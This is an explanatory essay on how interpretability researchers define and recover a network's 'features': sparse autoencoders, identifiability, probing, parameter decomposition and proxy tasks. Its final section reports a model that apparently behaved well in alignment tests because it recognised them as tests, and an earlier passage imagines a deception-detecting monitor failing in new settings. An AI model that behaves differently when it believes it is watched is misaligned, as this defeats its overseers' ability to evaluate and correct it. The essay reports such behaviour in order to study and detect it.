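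The proof is short for k = 1. An activation with only variable i active is a multiple of that variable's direction, so a dictionary that reconstructs it from a single latent must contain a direction along the same line. Two variables cannot share a latent, because their directions would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. Since there are m variables and m latents, each latent matches exactly one variable.

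This theorem is the strongest support the process view has for sparse dictionaries, but its conditions are far from being met in practice. One version requires k + 1 random examples of each set of k variables. With 16,384 variables and ten active at a time, that is more than 10³⁶ examples. This number is an upper bound, so fewer may suffice, but many combinations of topics and styles never occur in text. The theorem also covers only comparisons between dictionaries of the same width, and a researcher training a sparse autoencoder has to guess the width. The six-latent autoencoder that rebuilt the three arrows in the plane perfectly, using latents for pairs, is consistent with the theorem because it had twice as many latents as there were features. The relation f₁ + f₂ = −f₃ also violates the spark condition for k = 2.

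### What pairs of inputs add

Comparing related observations may be enough even if single observations are not. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that causal variables are identifiable, under mild assumptions, from pairs of samples taken before and after a random intervention, without labels for what it changed. They tested the idea on simple images, including simulated scenes of a robot moving objects.

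Joshi and colleagues adapted it to language models in the sparse shift autoencoder. It takes the difference between the activations of two texts and tries to rebuild this difference from a few changes. One of their examples compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The texts differ in evaluation, colour and texture, while shape and object stay the same. If ỹ and z̃ belong to the second text, then

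ỹ − y = A(z̃ − z)

Every variable with the same value in both texts cancels out. A language model may have far more variables than dimensions, but the autoencoder only has to handle those that vary within some pair. Its encoder and decoder are linear, with no threshold. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting the average size of the inferred changes.

Joshi and colleagues first show that perfect reconstruction of the differences determines the changes up to an invertible mixture, like the matrix M above. They then show that mixing the variables, beyond reordering and rescaling them, would increase the average number of non-zero changes, so the sparsest solution has the true variables up to order and scale. For this they assume that y = Az, that the directions of the varying variables are linearly independent, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. They also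 assume that the pairs are diverse enough that, for each variable, the pairs in which it stays fixed together include changes in all the others. For sentiment and topic, only sentiment must change in some pairs and only topic in others. With three variables, it would be enough if exactly two changed in every pair, as long as all three combinations occurred.

The guarantee fails when these assumptions are false. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method finds one variable for both, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out. It also fails if the model encodes the variables non-linearly, or if the number of variables that change across the pairs exceeds the number of dimensions in the activation. This limit conflicts with an advantage that Joshi and colleagues claim for the method, which is that a researcher can form pairs with almost no effort by drawing any two texts at random.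 Two random texts can differ in nearly anything, so nearly every variable would change in some pair, and Joshi and colleagues expect there to be many more variables than dimensions. The guarantee therefore requires pairs from a narrower set, which someone has to choose.

They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned variables with known labels and averages the strength of their correlations, so that 1 is a perfect match. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the new method's lead over ordinary sparse autoencoders was largest when the texts varied in two correlated ways, from English to French or from English to German. The new method scored 0.90 there, against 0.58 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and 0.50 to 0.55 for autoencoders the group trained themselves. On prompts about refusing requests,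 the new method scored 0.62 and Gemma Scope 0.61. On prompts about sycophancy with the smaller model Pythia-70M, the new method scored 0.43, the lowest of the five autoencoders.

These results support the theory in small, constructed sets of word pairs, where its assumptions roughly hold. The link to steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations, is less clear. Methods with higher scores generally steered more accurately. But when Joshi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more latents than there were varying concepts, its score fell substantially while its steering improved. Good steering is therefore not by itself evidence that a method has found the true variables.

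### The amortisation gap

The uniqueness results concern the best sparse code for each activation. Classical sparse coding finds this code by search. For every activation, it starts from a guess, then repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the reconstruction error and sets small values to zero. A sparse autoencoder learns one encoder during training, which then computes each code in a single step. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the loss of accuracy from using the encoder rather than the search.

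The three arrows in the plane show why the gap can be unavoidable. Suppose at most two of the three features occur together, with strengths that are never negative. The arrows divide the plane into three sectors. An activation inside a sector must come from the two features at its edges, so a search can identify them and solve for their strengths exactly. An encoder latent for f₁ has only one direction, w, with which to do the same job. For its value to equal the strength of f₁ when f₁ occurs alone or with either of the others, it needs

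w·f₁ = 1, w·f₂ = 0, w·f₃ = 0

But the three arrows add up to zero, so these dot products must too, while the equations require them to add up to 1. No encoder direction therefore satisfies all three equations, even though the right answer can be found.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version. When there are more features (N) than dimensions (M) and two or more features can be active together, an encoder made of one linear map and one non-linear function cannot recover every code, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that recovery is possible. Their argument starts from the fact that the linear map receives only M numbers, so its N outputs can vary in at most M independent ways, while the true codes vary in N.

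They then measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features per example. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known in advance, sparse coding matched the true codes over 10 per cent better than the other methods. They also trained an encoder with an extra hidden layer on activations from GPT-2. It reconstructed the activations slightly better than a sparse autoencoder with about the same L0, and its latents were about as easy to interpret. They used only the original kind of sparse autoencoder, and their artificial features were uncorrelated.

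Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the simple encoder to avoid finding features that the network itself cannot access. O'Neill and Klindt thought this might be too cautious, since a language model's activations result from many layers of computation. Whether the caution is justified depends on what a feature is. A more powerful encoder is better at finding features if they are variables of the process that produced the data, but if they are what the network computes with, such an encoder may recover variables that the network never uses.

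More recent work suggests that the main problem is the learned dictionary, not the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations, then replaced the one-step encoder with a search while keeping the learned dictionary. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. When they gave the search the true dictionary instead, it worked almost perfectly, even with 10,000 hidden variables.

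They also tested new combinations of familiar variables. The training data might contain z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. An autoencoder can then reconstruct the data well by treating evidence of z₂ as evidence of z₁, but this shortcut fails when z₁ appears with z₃. With the true dictionary, the search still led to about 97 per cent accuracy in predicting a label that depended on z₁. The sparse autoencoders did not reach this accuracy even with more training data.

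Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for codes and adjusting the directions, did much better on small problems. With 100 hidden variables, its mean correlation coefficient rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of training examples grew to 1,000, but it was about 0.3 with 10,000 variables. Neither method, therefore, can yet learn the right directions at the scale of a language model, and a better encoder alone would not fix this.

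The differences were small on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight sets of labelled texts. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with classical dictionary learning, 94.6 per cent with the sparse autoencoder and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. These tests did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and there was no true dictionary to check the directions against, so the results mainly show that the search is practical on a real model.

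### When nobody can write down the true variables

The main objection to the process view is that nobody knows z for natural language. Someone who programs a simulation of coloured blocks can list its hidden variables because they are in the program, but no such list exists for a newspaper article. One account of the article's origins might include the reporter's opinions and the editor's rules, while another might divide the same events into sarcasm, formality and haste. Both accounts could describe real causes while using different coordinates. The uniqueness theorems assume a particular z and show when a method recovers it, so they cannot be used to choose between the two accounts.

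Experiments on real text do not fill the gap either. When Joshi and colleagues score a method on sycophancy, they compare its learned variables with a benchmark's labels. A high score shows that a learned variable agrees with the label, but the label may combine several causes, such as a wish to please and a lack of knowledge. Researchers can build artificial data in which they know z, but those data may not closely resemble a language model's activations.

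Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that interpretability lacks true labels for concepts, and instead ask what a representation makes possible for someone who interacts with it in a particular way. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal which is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, texts that vary in sentiment but not in topic can reveal a distinction that ordinary texts leave hidden. Identifiability then describes which distinctions a given set of observations and interventions can settle, without implying that these form a complete list of the causes of language.

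This reply is good because it turns the theorems into practical advice. A researcher who wants separate variables for sentiment and topic learns which pairs of texts to collect, and can check whether the collection contains them. But the reply also gives up part of the original claim, because if the variables depend on which comparisons someone makes, z is no longer simply a fact about how the text was produced. The answer is still objective in the sense that, once the comparisons are fixed and the assumptions hold, it does not depend on the researcher's preferences or on the random initialization of a training run.

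The reply leaves open whether the network uses the variables. If a model's activations encoded a writer's mood linearly, and a well-chosen set of pairs could identify its direction, mood would be a feature on this view whether or not any later layer used it.

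## The view that features are variables the trained network uses

On the view that features are variables the network uses, a property counts as one of the network's features only if the network computes with it. Changing the feature's value should then change the output in a way that fits what the feature stands for. A model's activations can vary with a writer's mood, for example, even if the mood makes no difference to the next word the model predicts. Such a variable doesn't help explain how the network arrives at that word.

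In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that has effects, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what that state stands for, such as the text being in French. Researchers use "feature" for both. Regularities in the data and hidden causes are candidates for the content. The present view also requires later layers to respond to the vehicle.

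### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this condition into tests. She proposed three criteria for a layer's activations to represent a property:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

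She took the criteria from philosophical work on representation and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

A probe tests for information. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h bears about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − (average loss of the probe)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activation must carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the property. For example, if the subject of a sentence is equally often singular and plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. An average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

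To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher removes some of that information from the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and looks at the output. Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change must make the predictions of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in less certain, while probes for other properties keep nearly the same predictions. The output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If the two become equally likely after the change, the model was using the information that the subject is singular. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the change has affected something else.

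The misrepresentation criterion matters because people often want to explain a network's mistakes. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to an activation that represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher alters the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word.

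Real experiments only approximate these tests. The simplest way to remove a property is to delete the direction w that a probe has found, where w has length one:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

If the network also stores the property along a second direction, deleting the first may not change the output even though the network uses the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. In its experiments, one direction accounted for the full drop in accuracy on a parity task, but on a bracket-matching task, more than one was needed in some early layers. Another method keeps training new probes and deleting their directions until no new probe succeeds, but Harding points out that this can also damage information about other properties. She accepts that if two properties are so closely correlated that no change to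 the activations can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

### Information that later layers do not use

Probes can read information from activations even when the network makes little use of it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in an image. These networks divide the image into patches, each with its own activation, and make their prediction from an additional class token. In the final layers, probes could read the number of objects from the patches, including patches that showed only background. Yet replacing those activations with others had little effect on the answer. The proposed explanation is that the class token had already received the count and that attention, which moves information between tokens, no longer carried it from the patches.

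This is strong evidence against use, because replacing an activation replaces everything in it, so the result doesn't depend on finding the right direction to delete. But it applies only to those patches in those layers, since the network clearly uses the count elsewhere. In the early layers, by contrast, the object patches affected the prediction, but probes could not read the total from them, presumably because each patch contained evidence only of its own object.

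Language models show a similar gap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) distinguishes internal units of the small model Llama-3.2-1B that contribute to a probe's score from units that contribute to the model's prediction. Removing the units that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the model's top prediction, for any of four concepts. Because these units were chosen for not contributing to the prediction, this result partly just confirms that the selection worked, but it also shows that a probe can rely on parts of the network that don't affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that alignment with a probe does not by itself predict an effect on behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

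### What a larger network would learn

Harding's tests begin with a property that someone has already named, so they do not provide a list of properties worth testing. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, tentatively defines features as the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition might provide such a list.

One advantage of this definition is that it does not require people to understand a feature. It also explains why a polysemantic neuron does not represent one strange feature, because a network with more neurons would presumably use a separate one for each thing that neuron responds to. The definition excludes arbitrary mixtures of features for the same reason.

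Critics object that this definition explains little. It replaces the question of which properties are features with the equally hard question of which properties would get their own neurons in a large network. It also refers to a network other than the one under study, and a small network may never have learned what a large one would. The definition doesn't specify how large the network must be, either. A network with a neuron for giraffes might have another for fat giraffes if it were ten times larger, and the definition doesn't settle whether the smaller network was already using both features.

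### The network that draws animals

In a thought experiment about sparse autoencoders, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals in response to requests such as "draw me a giraffe". Its first thirty layers process the language and summarise the request as the values of fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers work out the shapes from these values, and none of their geometric calculations involves a variable for giraffes.

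Someone then trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the drawing layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guesses that the latents would stand for single animals, such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a wider autoencoder would add more specific ones, such as "fat giraffe". A researcher might conclude that the network was storing a great many animal concepts in superposition. Bushnaq accepts that this is true in a sense, because the activations determine which animal was requested, but he thinks it is a misleading account of how the network draws.

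His guess follows from the autoencoder's loss. Reconstructing the activation for a giraffe may take fifty active latents if there is one for each variable, but only one if there is a latent for each animal. If the dictionary has enough latents for all the animals, both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, and the sparsity penalty favours using one latent for each animal.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about new cases. If someone sets the fifty numbers by hand to values that suit a unicorn, the network will draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none and the first thirty layers could never have produced those values. A researcher could predict this from the fifty variables but not from a list of familiar animals. If each variable could take just ten values, the drawing layers could handle 10⁵⁰ combinations, far more than any dictionary could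 list.

Bushnaq concludes from this that an algorithm that works well across many cases compresses sparse generators into a few variables that can occur in any combination. Sparse generators are his term for the very large number of rare elements whose sums can describe data such as photographs. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because neither can be worked out from the other alone. Rare elements are partly redundant by comparison. If exactly one of a thousand animals is present, knowing that it is a giraffe rules out the other 999.

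He gives another example in which a network summarises images using two variables, how tree-like an object is and how large it is. A bush is moderately tree-like and small, a fir is very tree-like and large, and a house is large but not tree-like. A sparse autoencoder could find latents for "bush", "fir" and "house" even though the network computes only with the two variables. On this argument, a latent's sparsity is evidence about the data. It may even count against the latent being one of the network's variables, because a good algorithm would have compressed a sparse variable away.

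A reply in the same discussion accepted the argument for the drawing network but not for language models. The drawing network does the same simple task on every input, whereas a language model can do a huge number of tasks and does roughly one at a time. The variables for all these tasks would far outnumber the activation's dimensions, and most combinations of their values would make no sense. No text requires a model to keep track of the height of an animal it is drawing, the mood of a Latin verb and a half-finished Rust expression all at once. The model can therefore reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The variables within one task may all be active together, but each is rarely active overall because its task is rare.

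The reply also gives a reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to find such variables, at least sometimes. If there are 1,000 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common cases, a dictionary needs 50,000 latents to have one for every variable and a million to have one for every case. An autoencoder with 65,000 latents has room for all the variables but not all the cases.

This is a good answer to the claim that sparse variables cannot be the ones a general algorithm uses. It does not show that an autoencoder finds the right variables, because the sparsity penalty still favours latents for individual cases, and only the dictionary's limited size counteracts this. An autoencoder might represent common tasks by their cases and rare tasks by their variables, or leave rare tasks out. Making the dictionary wider would then improve reconstruction and sparsity while making the latents less like the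 variables the network uses. In the drawing network, a researcher could notice the mistake by counting dimensions, since all the activations would lie in a fifty-dimensional space, but this check is not available in a language model with more variables than dimensions.

### Features that the weights reveal

Training a network changes its weights, so any variable that it has learned to compute with should leave a trace in them. Heimersheim requires that model-features be recognisable from the weights without access to the full dataset. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues meet this requirement because their weight matrix has one column for each artificial feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Plotting the five columns shows the pentagon. A language model has no such matrix, since its inputs are tokens rather than features.

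Heimersheim proposes a test in which someone receives five real latents from a sparse autoencoder and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to say which are real. They may examine the network and run it on an individual prompt, but they may not use the dataset. There are 252 ways to choose five out of ten, so a correct answer would be unlikely to be luck. If nobody can do better than chance, that would suggest that the latents describe the activations but that nothing in the network singles them out. The result would depend heavily on how well the invented latents matched the real ones, because directions drawn at random might be easy to reject for uninteresting reasons.

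There is some reason to think the test can be passed. Toy models that compute with features in superposition treat feature directions differently from arbitrary ones. For instance, they may suppress the small false readings that overlapping directions cause while letting large readings through. A push along a feature direction should then affect the output differently from an equal push along another direction. Heimersheim reports such abnormal effects for the difference between two unrelated activations, a crude substitute for a model-feature. He also cites experiments in which the directions of latents had abnormal effects, but so did the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. An abnormal effect is therefore not enough to identify a latent as a model-feature.

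His practical concern is that the wrong features will fail in new situations. He imagines a language model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and an autoencoder with a latent that seems to represent strategic deception. The model has no variable for deception. Its deceptive moves come from other variables, including one for power dynamics, and happen to cluster along one direction in these games. A monitor that uses the latent would miss deception in other settings, even when the same power dynamics variable caused it.

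Heimersheim objects when an autoencoder learns a latent for a concept only because the concept is common in the autoencoder's training data. Training the autoencoder on the same texts as the model would not solve this, since a concept can be common in those texts without the model using it. He doesn't object when an autoencoder misses a feature because its training data lack the concept.

### Decomposing the weights

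Some researchers now look for a network's parts directly in its weights, an approach called parameter decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The paper describes an early method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which divides a trained network into components that add up to the original weights and keeps only the most influential components active on each input. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses simpler components and learns to estimate which ones are needed for each input.

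Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It starts from the fact that much of a network's work consists of multiplying activations by weight matrices. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple subcomponents and a remainder Δ, which training keeps small:

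W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

When the matrix acts on an activation x, subcomponent i contributes (vᵢ·x)uᵢ. The dot product vᵢ·x measures how far x points along vᵢ, and uᵢ is multiplied by that amount. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

A separate network then estimates each subcomponent's causal importance on each token as a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, weakening or removing the subcomponent should not change the output, while if g is 1, the subcomponent must stay at full strength.

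Training tests these estimates by multiplying each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1, running the altered model, and penalising any change in its predictions. Some multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others adversarially, to change the predictions as much as possible. Additional penalties keep the importance values low and favour splitting subcomponents that have several unrelated functions.

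The multipliers address the problem in Bushnaq's thought experiment. Suppose the drawing network has only two variables, one of its matrices passes both on unchanged, and three animals have the activations f₁, f₂ and f₃, the arrows at 120 degrees from the example of superposition. Each animal could have its own subcomponent, fᵢfᵢᵀ. For the first animal, f₁f₁ᵀ alone returns exactly f₁, but the other two subcomponents are unimportant only if the output is still f₁ when either or both are left on. With all three on and the remainder off, the output is 1.5f₁, which is too long, and with only the first two on, it points in the wrong direction.

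Two subcomponents that each read one of the variables pass the test. They add up to the original matrix, and when a variable is zero, its subcomponent contributes nothing whether it is on or off. Most animals need both, so this description is less sparse than the one with a subcomponent for each animal, but it still holds when the weights are changed. Bushnaq and colleagues expect, for the same reason, that their method will not divide a mechanism into ever narrower pieces.

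### Results on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile. They gave VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also trained transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input, and those with larger dictionaries used roughly proportionally more latents. This is the best evidence that the network, not the researcher, determines how many subcomponents VPD finds, although a stable count does not prove that they are the right ones.

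The main decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many were easy to describe. One responded to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to opening angle brackets. A language model picking out the odd example from a set of texts scored about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

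The researchers also traced how the model closes an angle bracket. After an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents in later layers reduced this to 0.046. The model still predicted a closing symbol but was less able to choose the right kind, which fits the "expected way" in Harding's test.

A small set of parts that reproduces a network's output is not necessarily the set that the network uses. In the same example, the researchers tried a simpler method, looking for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make the prediction alone, and found only 14. That set failed completely once adversarial multipliers partly restored the subcomponents it had left out. Removing the output of an attention layer lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015 in the original model, but the probability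 stayed close to 1 in a reduced version that kept only the selected subcomponents.

As a further test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They changed the output of a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

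*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to a larger model, GPT-2 small. It divides all 72 of the model's weight matrices into 442,368 components and recovers parts of a well-known circuit that predicts which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern in this circuit. This is direct evidence that the pair matters, though researchers already knew about this circuit. The paper also reports that some mechanisms remained mixed together and may need a finer decomposition.

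The reconstructions are still far from complete. The small model's average loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with some causal importance. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training compute. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for a given loss when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

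The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial changes. The KL divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Parts that the method had labelled unimportant could therefore still ruin the output in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, so researchers have to decide how much robustness to require.

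Parameter decomposition does not fully meet Heimersheim's requirement either, because it needs data to estimate which subcomponents matter. But it can be used to check a latent. If the latent's direction matches one that a weight matrix reads, and removing the corresponding subcomponent changes the output as expected, there is good reason to think the latent is a model-feature. That conclusion still depends on how the method defines simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues use subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction, and say they are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one.

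## The view that features depend on the purpose of the description

On a fourth view, there is no one right list of features. The first three views assume that there is one, determined by the data, the process behind the data or the network's weights. A network is a very long series of multiplications, additions and thresholds, which people can summarise in more than one way. On this fourth view, a feature is a term in such a summary, and the best summary depends on its purpose, such as predicting an answer, removing an unwanted behaviour or proving that a certain error cannot occur.

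The way researchers use the word "feature" gives this view some support. When asked for a definition, they tend to compare interpretability to recovering a program's source code and say that features are the basic variables of the network's algorithm. In practice, they often use the word for any notable property of the input that the model represents and that they can manipulate with sensible results, such as the language of a text. Theorists often skip the question because they choose the features themselves and feed them in. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) points out that the choice of definition matters, because if features are the intermediate values of a computation, a network could work entirely with features in superposition even though many of them match no concept that people would find interpretable.

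### Eggs and cubes

Suppose someone fine-tunes an image model to name four kinds of object: red cubes ("rubes"), red eggs ("reggs"), blue cubes ("blubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs"). A researcher then studies one layer using twenty pictures. The layer's activation is mainly

x = c·r + s·q

Here c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, s is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, and r and q are perpendicular directions of length one. The next layer uses colour and shape to choose the word. The network also has weaker variables for other clues, such as fur, which makes an object slightly more likely to be a blegg.

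The researcher could describe this layer with two features, colour and shape, or with four features, one for each kind of object, with directions r + q, r − q, −r + q and −r − q. The researcher could also list what happens for each of the twenty pictures. The first description uses the variables of the algorithm, the second sorts inputs into cases, and the third is a lookup table. These descriptions lie on a spectrum and differ in what they allow someone to predict about a new picture.

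| Description | Prediction for a new picture | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | The right word for any clear combination, even one missing from the twenty pictures | A picture where a weaker clue decides, such as a furry purple egg |
| Four kinds of object | The same word as for earlier objects of that kind | A purple cube, or a kind missing from the twenty pictures |
| Twenty pictures | None, unless it repeats one of the twenty | Any other picture |

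Even the description that uses the network's own variables can fail for the furry purple egg. Suppose the network's preference for "blegg" over "regg" is −2c + 0.5h, where h is 1 for a furry object and 0 for a smooth one. In the twenty pictures c is always +1 or −1, so fur never changes the answer, and colour and shape predict every word correctly. When c is 0, as it is for a purple egg, fur alone determines the answer. For a large network, any description short enough for a person to use will leave out some variables like h.

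Describing the network in terms of colour and shape is still more useful for predicting what happens when someone alters it. On this description, if a researcher erases the colour component, the network will confuse rubes with blubes and reggs with bleggs, but never cubes with eggs. A list of four unrelated objects gives no reason to expect that pattern.

A sparse autoencoder would probably learn latents for the objects rather than the properties. Its latents can't be negative, so it would need four for the properties (red, blue, cube and egg), the same number as for the objects. Ignoring fur, either set reconstructs the activations exactly, but each picture activates two property latents and only one object latent. If most bleggs are furry, the object latents also reconstruct better, because a latent for bleggs can include their usual fur. With twenty latents, the autoencoder could have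 one for each picture and reproduce every detail. Widening the dictionary can therefore shift the description from variables towards memorised cases, as in Bushnaq's example of the network that draws animals.

On the purpose view, the object latents can still be useful despite this. Programmers often test software by dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then trying a few from each group. If the image model treats all rubes alike, someone checking whether small changes to a picture can fool it has four cases to examine instead of endless pictures. But they need evidence that the model does treat rubes alike, and a few unusual rubes can undermine that evidence.

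Even memorised items are sometimes the right features. A celebrity's date of birth can't be worked out from a general rule, so a model that outputs many of them correctly has presumably stored them one by one. A list of individual facts may be the shortest accurate description of that part of the network, though another part may follow a general rule.

### Three accounts of one small network

The image model's variables are clear only because they are stipulated. Finding such variables in a trained network is difficult even when the network is tiny, as the study of modular addition shows. In this task, a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, much as people add hours on a clock.

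*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reported that such a network turns its inputs a and b into sines and cosines, and then uses a familiar identity:

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

Here w is a frequency the network has learned. The left-hand side requires multiplication, but the layer that seemed to perform it can only add weighted inputs and apply a threshold. The researchers ran the layer on every possible pair of inputs and argued that multiplication described its output well, but they did not explain how it multiplied.

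One of them later proposed a mechanism, based on other toy networks. The product of two numbers x and y is a difference of two squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A layer with thresholds can approximate each square by joining short straight lines, so the network might multiply by subtracting one approximate square from another.

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) found a different mechanism. Leaving aside a factor that depends on a − b, the layer approximates this integral over all angles φ from −π to π:

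∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wn + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − n))

Here n is a candidate answer, and the right-hand side is largest when n is the correct remainder. Each neuron handles one angle and contributes one narrow strip of the area under the curve. The sum of these strips approximates the integral, and no neuron has to multiply or square anything.

Which account someone needs depends on the question. The first account is enough to explain why the network gives the right answers, but they need the third to predict what happens when neurons are missing. Removing every second strip should leave a coarser but usable approximation, while removing all the strips on one side should distort the result.

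But this history only partly supports the purpose view. It shows that a description can match a layer on every possible input and still leave out how the layer works. Yet the second and third accounts had the same purpose, to explain the mechanism, and the third did it better. That seems possible only if there was something about the neurons to get right. The history doesn't show whether larger networks have equally definite variables. So far, confident claims to have found a network's true variables have been about toy models trained on algorithmic tasks like this one.

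### What a set of interactions can distinguish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues offer a more exact version of the view. They argue that evidence about a network picks out an equivalence class, a set of descriptions that nobody can tell apart using the interactions available. Their two iron filings belong to the same class until someone brings a magnet. In the egg-and-cube network, someone who only compares reconstructions cannot choose between the property latents and the object latents. Erasing the colour component and watching which words the network confuses can distinguish the two descriptions, as the magnet distinguishes the filings.

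They compare the members of such a class to Cartesian and polar coordinates. A point has different coordinates in the two systems, but the distances between points are the same in both, and neither system is the true one. Similarly, knowledge of a network would be about whatever stays the same across all the descriptions that fit the evidence.

How far a description must separate the variables also depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work with any reversible linear mixing of them. In the earlier example of sentiment and sport, a classifier for positive texts can recover z₁ by adding the mixed variables z₁ − z₂ and z₂. Steering requires at least that the directions for one concept be separated, as a group, from those for other concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the variables to be separated individually.

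Researchers' claims are often less precise about this than their experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For example, researchers may say that a model "encodes" a concept when their experiment shows only that a probe can predict the concept. The claims were graded partly by the verbs used, so some of the gap may reflect habits of phrasing. Still, readers of such papers can't easily tell whether the features are supposed to be the network's own variables or a convenient way of predicting its behaviour.

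### Success on tasks in place of true features

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that similar doubts had led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They propose judging research by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models with a clear measure of success. Each test should track progress towards a larger goal, such as finding out whether a future model is scheming against its developers.

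Their own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. But they could not say what the improvement meant, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the latents became useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected a classifier built on a few latents to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly did not. Like Peng and colleagues, they consider latents more useful for discovery, such as uncovering a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

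The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in an existing set of tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Directions taken from sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider the result important because it repaired a broken test, whether or not the direction was one of the model's basic variables.

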